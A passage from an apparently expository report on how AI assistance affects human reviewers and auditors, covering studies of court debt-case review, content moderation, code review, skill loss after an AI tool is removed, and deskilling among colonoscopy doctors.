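### Checking debt cases for a court

So far, the evidence for better findings has depended on auditors' own verdicts. A study of court records uses an independent standard and also measures time. If a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor win uncontested. Since the defendant isn't there to point out mistakes in the creditor's paperwork, court staff have to look for them. This makes the staff auditors of records, although a legal checklist tells them which defects to look for.

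At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys have an average of four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

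They then built an AI assistant that marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links its explanation to quotations in the file. After 66 law students had 80 minutes of training, the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with reference labels set by a majority vote of three trained research assistants.

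| What the reviewer checks | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone | Defects caught, without → with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 → 31 of 32 | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 → 12 of 14 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 → 12 of 19 | 31% |
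| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | No defects | 7% |
| Sworn statement | 97% | 99% | 98% | No defects | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 → 17 of 18 | 24% |

The average gain was 5.3 percentage points, and the improvements in the first three rows are statistically reliable. Assisted students did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. This would be complementarity if the differences were real, but they could be due to chance.

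This was answer-first assistance, which had made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences in the fact-checking study. It helped in this study, probably because the AI was more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement. The assisted students still accepted some wrong recommendations that unassisted students avoided, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The quotations let them check quickly.

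Roughly nine-tenths of the improvement in accuracy came from assisted students rejecting valid paperwork less often. The published rates imply that false alarms fell from about 145 without the assistant to about 75 with it. Over the same reviews, unassisted students missed 22 of 89 defects and assisted students missed 14. Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students caught were cases where the amount requested didn't match the complaint. Among the defects serious enough to prevent judgment, the assisted group caught nine of 11 and the unassisted group caught eight.

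Fewer false alarms help, because an unjustified objection delays a valid claim and uses up the court's time. But the court seems more inclined to accept flawed requests than to reject valid ones. It had granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have ruled out judgment. Most of the measured benefit came from correcting the students' tendency to reject, a mistake the court seldom makes. The assistant might help the court more than it helped the students, because there are more missed defects to catch, or staff might click past its warnings to keep up with the queue. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show which of these happens.

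### More accurate but no faster

Students with AI help spent 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, a reduction of about a quarter. Over seven requirements, this cut the average time per case by a minute and a half, from just under six minutes to a little over four. Court attorneys already take about four minutes, so they may have little time to save, and the benefit for them would have to come from catching more defects in that time.

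Students generally saved the most time when they had to search many pages for one fact. They saved less time on the question of who had owned the debt, which requires more reasoning, and that saving was not statistically reliable.

Other reviewers have gained accuracy without gaining speed. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested an AI at Google with reviewers who decide whether reported posts break the company's rules. The AI highlighted words in each post that explained its verdict. Reviewers' recall, the share of rule-breaking posts they caught, rose by nine percentage points. Their precision, the share of posts they flagged that did break the rules, rose by 11 points. Review time did not change significantly.

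This result is relevant to auditors, even though the reviewers didn't choose what to examine, because highlighting helps people search within a post. It is weaker evidence than the court study because the reviewers had volunteered for the feature, and the researchers compared their two weeks with it to their previous two weeks without it. A change in the posts or a little extra practice could explain some of the gain.

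AI help shows no sign of saving time in code review either. In a July 2023 trial described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), a company gave about half of its developers a tool that comments automatically on code. The trial detected no significant change in how long reviews took or in the time developers actively spent on them. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a complete list of the planted faults, but these developers still finished no sooner than those who worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. An auditor who saves a lot of time with such a tool may have skipped that checking.

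### What saved time is worth

Speed alone can improve oversight when there is more to examine than people have time for. For example, a reviewer might have 400 files, one in ten of them defective, and time to open only 100. If she notices 80% of the defects in the files she opens, she finds eight. A tool that cuts her time per file by a quarter lets her open 133. If she judges as well as before, she now finds between ten and eleven defects, a third more.

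If the faster pace makes her careless and she notices only 60% of the defects, she again finds eight. She also approves about five defective files instead of two, and people may trust an approved file more than one nobody has opened.

When reviewers already examine every case, working faster helps them find more only if they spend the saved time on closer checks. In Los Angeles, saving a minute and a half per case would free about 750 hours a year if it applied to all of the roughly 30,000 annual requests. Several judges there are considering stricter rules on what counts as evidence, and the saved hours could go toward the extra checking those rules would require. The court could instead cut staff, or the time could go to new cases, since collections cases are increasing and Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to use AI to file even more.

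Thomas and colleagues considered a different way to save time, in which the AI discards clearly unfounded reports before reviewers see them. This routes reports rather than assisting reviewers with their judgments. About 90% of the reports in the queue were unfounded, and the researchers estimated from 2,700 items that the AI could remove 41.5% of the work while passing on 95.1% of the posts that broke the rules. They ran the AI only in the background, without acting on its decisions, so reviewers did not experience this saving.

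On those numbers, the AI would remove about 1,120 items from review, including roughly 13 that break the rules. This would be worthwhile if reviewers used the freed time to catch more than 13 equally serious violations they would otherwise have missed. The pilot could not show whether they would. Speed also matters, because people keep seeing harmful posts until someone takes them down. Moving the most likely violations to the front of the queue could therefore reduce harm even if reviewers made the same decisions.

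A chatbot auditor can always use extra time, because there are always more questions to ask. In the shopping study, students had 12 minutes with or without an AI drafting their reports. With the AI, they sent 62 more probes in total, less than one extra per student, and produced reports three times as long, which someone else then has to read and verify. If the people who fix the chatbot are already behind, a faster auditor mainly adds to their backlog. She might do more for safety by using the time to repeat her successful probes, discard false alarms, and retest after each fix.

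## What evaluators can do once the tool is taken away

Evaluators may lose their AI tool temporarily in an outage, or permanently if their employer stops paying for it. They may also have to work without it because it is what they are checking. To study how people cope, researchers let them work with AI for a while, then remove it and give them new problems. Few of these experiments involve checking whether something is true, and most test people within minutes. Many use fractions, puzzles or board games, so they apply to raters and auditors only by analogy.

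### Four weeks of telling real news from fake

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what raters do. Participants saw images with news captions, some real and some AI-generated, in three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed those four with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web. It tried to talk participants out of wrong answers and confirmed right ones. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

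Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. People who began with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who began with the right one kept it in 99%.

The researchers measured unassisted accuracy at both ends of each session, with different results.

| When people judged new items alone | Time since they last used the chatbot | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
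|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | Two weeks | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
| End of the session | Minutes | −15.3 points |

Rani and colleagues emphasize the larger fall and conclude that AI may degrade people's long-term ability to detect misinformation. The smaller fall is better evidence about the long term, because it was measured after people had gone two weeks without the chatbot. It isn't statistically significant, so the study detected neither a lasting loss nor a lasting gain, and the interval makes a large gain unlikely.

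When people gave their answers at the end of a 40-minute session, they may have been tired or still in the habit of leaving the checking to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues mention both possibilities and suggest that people partly recovered between sessions. But the difference between the two declines could be due to chance, based on a rough calculation from their statistics.

The end-of-session fall in accuracy came almost entirely from the fakes, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks while barely changing on real items. If people had simply become more willing to call items real, they should have scored higher on the real ones, unless they already got nearly all of those right. It seems more likely that they examined the fakes less closely.

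Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so nobody knows how people would have done over the same four weeks without it. They might have lost interest by the third session, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. The items in week 4 might also have been harder, since the researchers spread only 49 items over the whole study. If a no-AI group had also fallen by 15 points, the chatbot would not have caused the drop. If practice had instead raised that group's accuracy by ten points, the chatbot would have left its users 25 points worse off. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) can't be calculated without such a group. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need this comparison to separate loss of skill from reliance on AI.

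Participants' own impressions were a poor substitute for a test. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical and came to trust the AI. One of them first said that it had taught them nothing because it cited no sources, and four weeks later credited it with teaching them to compare sources. The group as a whole had not improved. (The classification itself is loose, since the same participant's comments illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".)

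The two delayed verification tests described earlier, one by Churina and colleagues and one in the health-claims study that Trattner reports, leave the question open because neither could rule out a five-point difference.

### Minutes after the assistant disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, included the comparison group that the news study lacked. (This is a different team from the one that studied persuasive style in debates.) In three experiments, they randomly assigned people to work alone or with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, had each problem's solution in advance, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked on the same three problems alone. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

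| Task | People analysed | Correct on final problems: AI group, no-AI group | Skipped: AI group, no-AI group | Effect on correct answers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 of 354 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with an improved design | 585 of 667 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 of 201 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the no-AI group and only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who couldn't do fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points, which is the more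 trustworthy estimate.

Part of each gap comes from people giving up. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could itself be due to chance. The instructions may have encouraged skipping, because people knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score. A rater whose employer checks her work has more reason to persist.

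Reading comprehension is the closest of these tasks to evaluation, since a rater also reads a passage and decides what it supports. Loss of skill is the least plausible explanation on this task, because people had the assistant for only five questions and adults don't lose the ability to read in ten minutes. More likely, they put in less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once an AI has answered in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before. The researchers say they can't tell whether that feeling fades by the next morning or builds up over months of use.

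The no-AI group spent the first part of the session practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake. The six-point gap on fractions may therefore include that group's gains as well as any loss in the AI group.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), as Fan summarises it, professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the work significantly faster. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that their weaknesses included reading code and finding bugs, which are skills that code auditors need. But Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples, and a quiz on one new library doesn't show whether experienced engineers became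 worse at reviewing code they already understood.

### When good scores with AI go with poor scores later

Raters who do best with a tool may not do best without it. In a study of the board game Othello, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that people who played better with AI help played worse without it. In theaided group, 111 people played the end of a game while consulting an AI that could identify the best next move. Another 100 played it without AI. Everyone then played two similar endgames alone.

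People using the AI finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, people who had used the AI had only a quarter of a disc more than the other group, with a plausible range from 0.6 fewer to 1.1 more. They still rated their success in these games higher than the other group did.

Within the AI group, people's scores with the AI correlated at −0.31 with their scores alone. The researchers also split the 97 people who finished every game by whether they did well in each part.

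| | Did well alone | Did badly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Did well with AI | 11 | 18 |
| Did badly with AI | 45 | 23 |

Among players who did well with the AI, 38% did well alone, compared with 66% of those who did badly with it. How people used the AI helps to explain this. Players who more often asked it for a move tended to do better with it and worse later. One player sent "now?" four times in a 68-second conversation, won narrowly with 33 discs, and then averaged 24 alone. Another, who described the assistant as not helpful, asked about general principles but never for a move. That player lost badly with 19 discs but then averaged 36 alone, tying for the best in the study.

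The AI group did as well afterwards as the group without AI, so the negative correlation doesn't show that the AI made anyone worse at Othello. A player's score with AI probably reflected how often they asked it for the answer, and players who wanted to work the answer out themselves may have been better learners from the start. If a tool is usually right, ranking raters by their assisted accuracy favours those who copy it, and an employer who uses that ranking may promote them to jobs that involve overruling the tool.

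Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. They tested people alone, gave some of them AI help for 20 minutes, and then tested everyone alone again. The AI would reveal the correct position of one object for a small deduction from the score. Predictions of final scores based on the middle phase were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not.

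In the final phase, AI users placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute and non-users placed 3.86. The 75 non-users evidently include the 42 people in the no-AI group, who never had the choice, so only 33 people turned the help down. The two rates therefore don't simply compare people who accepted help with people who declined it.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but their differences are less clear. From the first phase to the last, the rate rose by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help slows learning, but the difference between cheap help and none passes only a lenient statistical test. Final accuracy was practically the same in all three groups. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI. Every group improved on average, so the AI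 at most made that improvement smaller.

Puzzles and endgames resemble evaluation less than news items do, because they have one correct solution and don't require anyone to judge whether a source is reliable.

### Hints and answers

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people with the AI how they had mainly used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Correct on final problems | Skipped | Change in correct answers from the pretest |
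|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the AI, and people who asked for answers did clearly worse. But the people who chose hints may have differed from those who chose answers before they used the AI. The groups in the last two rows worked almost entirely without AI help, yet their scores still differ by 12 points. The AI's help can't have caused that difference, so the people who declined it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and may have been unable to detect one.

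To separate the effect of a form of help from the kind of person who chooses it, researchers have to assign the help themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Fan reports that students with an unrestricted tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Other students used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and not detectably worse on the exam.

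This is the best evidence that the form of help matters, because the same model had different effects depending on how it was set up. It is weaker evidence that hints teach. Practice scores more than doubled with the guarded tutor, but students who used it had no detectable advantage on the exam over students who had practised alone. Fan points out that the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that design can reduce the harm.

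The news study offers weak evidence of the same pattern. In conversations about fakes, guiding questions from the chatbot were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation and higher accuracy on new items afterwards. But Rani and colleagues examined 21 such strategies, and the association with later accuracy was barely significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

How people ask for help can also change the kind of help they get. Li and colleagues reworded real messages from the Othello study and sent them to the AI again with the same board and conversation history. The AI more often gave the answer outright when they turned a message into a request for the next move, and more often described the board when they turned it into a question about the previous move. Players who thought aloud by naming a square and asking whether it was good also tended to get a direct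 answer rather than an explanation. Similarly, a rater who writes "I think this is false, am I right?" may get a verdict, whereas asking "what would make this false?" leaves her more of the reasoning to do.

The amount of thinking people do before they ask for help may matter more than how often they ask. In the logic-puzzle study, the number of requests did not predict later improvement once the researchers accounted for initial ability, but the share of time people spent working alone before asking did. An extra minute alone, out of 20, went with answers that were about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster in the final phase. Wu and colleagues did not control how long people worked alone, so motivation could explain this association too.

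### Making people judge first

Designers can require that independent effort, for example by hiding the AI's verdict until the evaluator has entered her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that making people request help can reduce over-reliance. This is a benefit while people have the tool, but someone who catches more of an AI's mistakes because she has to give her own verdict first may return to her old accuracy once the tool and the requirement are gone.

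Learning research also gives some reason to expect a lasting benefit. Fan describes "desirable difficulties", the principle that practice that feels harder often leads to more durable learning, because the effort of recalling, checking and correcting is part of how people learn. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting students to explain things to themselves produced moderate gains. In their Othello study, players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later finished with 1.8 more discs per game than people who had never had the AI. But these players chose to think aloud, and the researchers did not test whether telling others to do so would help.

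The health-claims study directly tested whether people verify better later if they have to judge before seeing the tool's verdict, and it detected no advantage. A forced first answer may not take much effort, since a rater with a quota can click "accurate" on every sentence to make the verdict appear.

The kind of explanation an AI gives with its verdict may also affect what people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) compared unilateral explanations, which give reasons for the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which explain why that choice is better than the one the person would probably have made. For a rater, a unilateral explanation might cite a trial that contradicts a sentence, while a contrastive one would add why the popular article that seems to support the sentence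 is misleading. Trattner reports that people who had received contrastive explanations made better independent decisions immediately afterwards than people who had received unilateral ones. The task was recommending exercises, which resembles rating because people apply general knowledge to individual cases. This comparison doesn't show whether either group did better than people who had practised alone.

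In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, which is what people learn while using AI for some other purpose. Trattner concludes from their work that the form of assistance matters. Wu and colleagues conclude that help can be beneficial when it builds understanding instead of letting people bypass the task. On that view, Ruth, the invented rater who judges from quotations, should learn more from her tool than Carol, who copies verdicts.

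However, more effort isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students given specific directions had about three times higher odds of revising their work than those given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts, and a new rater who sees "consider the quality of your sources" may have the same problem.

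Another option is to let people do the whole task and then have the AI assess their attempt. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan also describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Something similar could work for raters if the tool showed them the evidence they had missed only after they submitted a verdict. Those verdicts would be made without the tool's help, so the organisation might do this only for a training batch.

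### Null results and longer delays

Taking AI away doesn't always reveal a loss of skill. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny and colleagues (2024) tested people on a series of linked decisions. According to Trattner, AI helped at the time, and the study detected neither a later loss of skill nor any learning that carried over. The Othello study had much the same result. These results don't rule out small effects in either direction, but they are evidence against the idea that any use of AI immediately makes people noticeably worse.

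Studies with longer delays have had mixed results. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. By contrast, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

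The largest study, by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Trattner reports that after the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how early adopters would otherwise have compared with later ones.

All three studies are about learning school or course material. An exam mostly tests what people know, but a rater can look facts up and needs to know how to weigh them. A chatbot that explains concepts well could raise exam scores without making anyone better at noticing that a source doesn't support a claim.

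### What this means for raters and auditors

People who learn a task with an AI that gives them answers often do worse, right after losing it, than people who practised alone. A company that trains new raters on a tool that displays verdicts therefore has some reason to expect them to learn less than if they checked sentences themselves. Tools that give hints, or evidence without a verdict, seem safer, but nobody has shown that they leave raters better at checking claims than ordinary practice does.

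This evidence isn't enough to estimate the size of the shortfall. The six-point difference in the better fractions experiment comes from a different task, fifteen minutes of work and three test problems. Unaided accuracy rose in the later wave of fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind, but their earlier practice was not randomly assigned. These experiments also don't show what happens to people who were already skilled, which is the concern behind the study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

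Almost all of these experiments also made sure the AI was right. Liu and colleagues gave theirs the solutions, Li and colleagues supplied the best move, Wu and colleagues made theirs infallible, and Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that their system had got wrong. Participants could therefore sensibly copy the AI and had no reason to practise doubting it. Raters, however, work with tools that make mistakes. The tool in the Google DeepMind study was wrong on about 40% of the hard sentences. Regular mistakes might push raters to keep checking and so preserve their skill, or raters might learn to make the same mistakes. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

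None of these experiments tested auditors. The Othello study offers an analogy, since a suggested move resembles a suggested test message, and players who relied on suggested moves tended to do worse alone. Wu and colleagues also cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues (2025), in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it prescribed a move or directed the player's attention. Similarly, an audit tool could write the message to send to a shopping chatbot, or it could point out that nobody has yet tested the chatbot's health claims and leave the auditor to invent the test. The second design seems more likely to keep auditors in practice at inventing tests, but this is a guess. It could be checked by giving auditors who had used each design an unfamiliar system and no tool.

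An organisation that hires raters regularly could run the missing experiment. It could randomly assign new recruits to start with a tool that gives verdicts, a tool that gives only evidence, or no tool, and test them all without AI a month later. It could then give every group the tool with some wrong verdicts planted in it, and count how many each group catches.

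## Loss of skill in experienced professionals, and when it matters

Experienced evaluators already know how to work without an AI tool and could lose that skill, whereas a new recruit who starts with one may never learn it.

### Three ways to do worse without a tool

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. A person who does poorly on a test without the AI tool may instead never have had the ability, or may still have it but pay less attention because they are used to having help.

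Suppose three raters each score 65% on the day their tool breaks down. Ana scored 75% before she had the tool, and after a week of working hard without it she still scores 65%. Ben has had the tool since his first day and has never scored more than 65% without it. Chloe also used to score 75%, and by the second day she is back at 75%. Only Ana has lost a skill. Ben needs teaching, and Chloe may just need to know that nobody is checking her work. To distinguish these cases, their employer needs their scores from before they had the tool and from a second test after they have had time to readjust.

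Doctors worry about cases like Ben's too. An editorial quoted in the limbic's article *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave an influential argument for expecting deskilling. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch over automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

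1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest.
2. People therefore step in mostly when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than routine operation.
3. Skills fade without use. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. Automation therefore takes away the practice that people need for the tasks it leaves them.

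Watching the machine doesn't replace that practice. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reports a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

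Routing similarly gives raters the hardest cases, since they see only what the AI is unsure about. But the third step of the argument applies less well to them. A plant operator may go weeks without touching the controls, whereas a rater under routing checks difficult sentences all day and may get more practice at them than before.

An experienced rater loses practice at catching the AI's confident mistakes, because under routing no rater sees the sentences the AI is confident about. The accuracy figures from the Google DeepMind fact-checking study imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of those sentences. A newcomer also loses the easy sentences she could have learned the job on.

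Bainbridge's argument applies more directly to an evaluator who approves what an AI produces. An auditor whose tool writes the test messages gets little practice at writing them, but must write them herself when the tool's suggestions are no longer useful.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for loss of skill among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

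In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

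| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unassisted rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding something were still about 31% lower.

The last two rows give a Tool-Removal Cost of about three points, which could be due to chance. A hospital with only those rows might conclude that the AI was slightly helpful. But judging by the first row, the AI may have made up only about half of what the doctors had lost. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier randomised trials could also have exaggerated the benefits of AI, if using it had already made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used as the comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial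 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. After the AI arrived, 55% were women, down from 62%, and the median age was 59, down from 62. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

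Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 as a result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. This is possible, but the doctors were also doing less screening, so their total workload may not have risen nearly as much.

The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who look for longer tend to find more, so shorter inspections could explain the whole fall. This would count against the deskilling explanation only if a crowded schedule had shortened the inspections. If the AI had made doctors less thorough, the shorter inspections would be part of its effect.

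Nineteen doctors is also a small group, and the fall differed greatly between women and men. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more, and the difference may be due to a few individuals. It could also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be closer to average the next time. Budzyń and colleagues raise that possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

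In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find it difficult to reconcile a real loss of skill with the study's other results, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first result is weak evidence against deskilling. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and this 20% drop was almost as large proportionally as the drop in the detection rate and just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas are better evidence, because they stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. Perhaps the doctors overlooked mainly small growths. But they found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate change.

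The study's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI over the same months. If detection had also fallen at such centres, AI would not be the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions that seasonal variation could have lowered detection.

The researchers accept much of this. Replying to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that shares the study's title, they call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that only careful trials can show whether the effect is real.

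Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors performed 648 unassisted diagnostic examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to lose an ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But the Polish doctors could see when the AI was off, so they would have had to carry a habit over from the days when it was on, which would make them more like Chloe than Ana.

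### Norway and Japan

If the problem was a habit, it should fade once doctors stop using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

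| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

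The two studies can be reconciled in other ways. The experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues say that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian measure also excludes very small growths, which are the ones the Polish doctors may have missed. The trial also did not establish that skill stayed the same, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

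The less experienced doctors' results don't resolve Ben's problem. By the last phase, these doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, and they would probably have improved over that time anyway. The study had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their improvement.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its doctors kept using AI for some examinations but not others. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unassisted examinations, while the rates of those who started low did not change significantly. This is evidence against the idea that regular use of AI must make doctors worse, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

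The same data started a dispute about what doctors notice while the AI is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and the tumours averaged two centimetres across, so differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. The dispute doesn't bear on whether doctors lost skill. Still, the programmers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help showed a similar pattern, reporting more minor faults but no increase in serious ones.

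### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, sixteen experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. With the least automation, they had to use their instruments to work out where they were and where to go next.

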